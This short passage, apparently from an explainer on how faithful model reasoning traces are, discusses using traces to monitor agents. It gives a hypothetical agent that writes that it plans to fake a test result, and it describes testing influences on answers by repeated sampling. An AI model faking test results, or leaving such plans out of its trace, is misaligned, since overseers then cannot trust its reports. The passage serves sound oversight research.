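An unfaithful trace can still be useful evidence about behaviour. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that, for monitoring, the text only has to correlate with what the model does, not mirror its computation. If an agent writes that it plans to fake a test result, someone should check the test. But a trace that mentions no such plan is weaker evidence that the agent behaved well.

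Readers who suspect a particular influence can often test it without seeing the raw trace. In the bathroom example, they could ask the question 100 times with the contractor's remark and 100 times without it. If the model answered 60 square feet 40 times with the remark and twice without it, the remark affected the answer, whatever unit conversions the reasoning contains.
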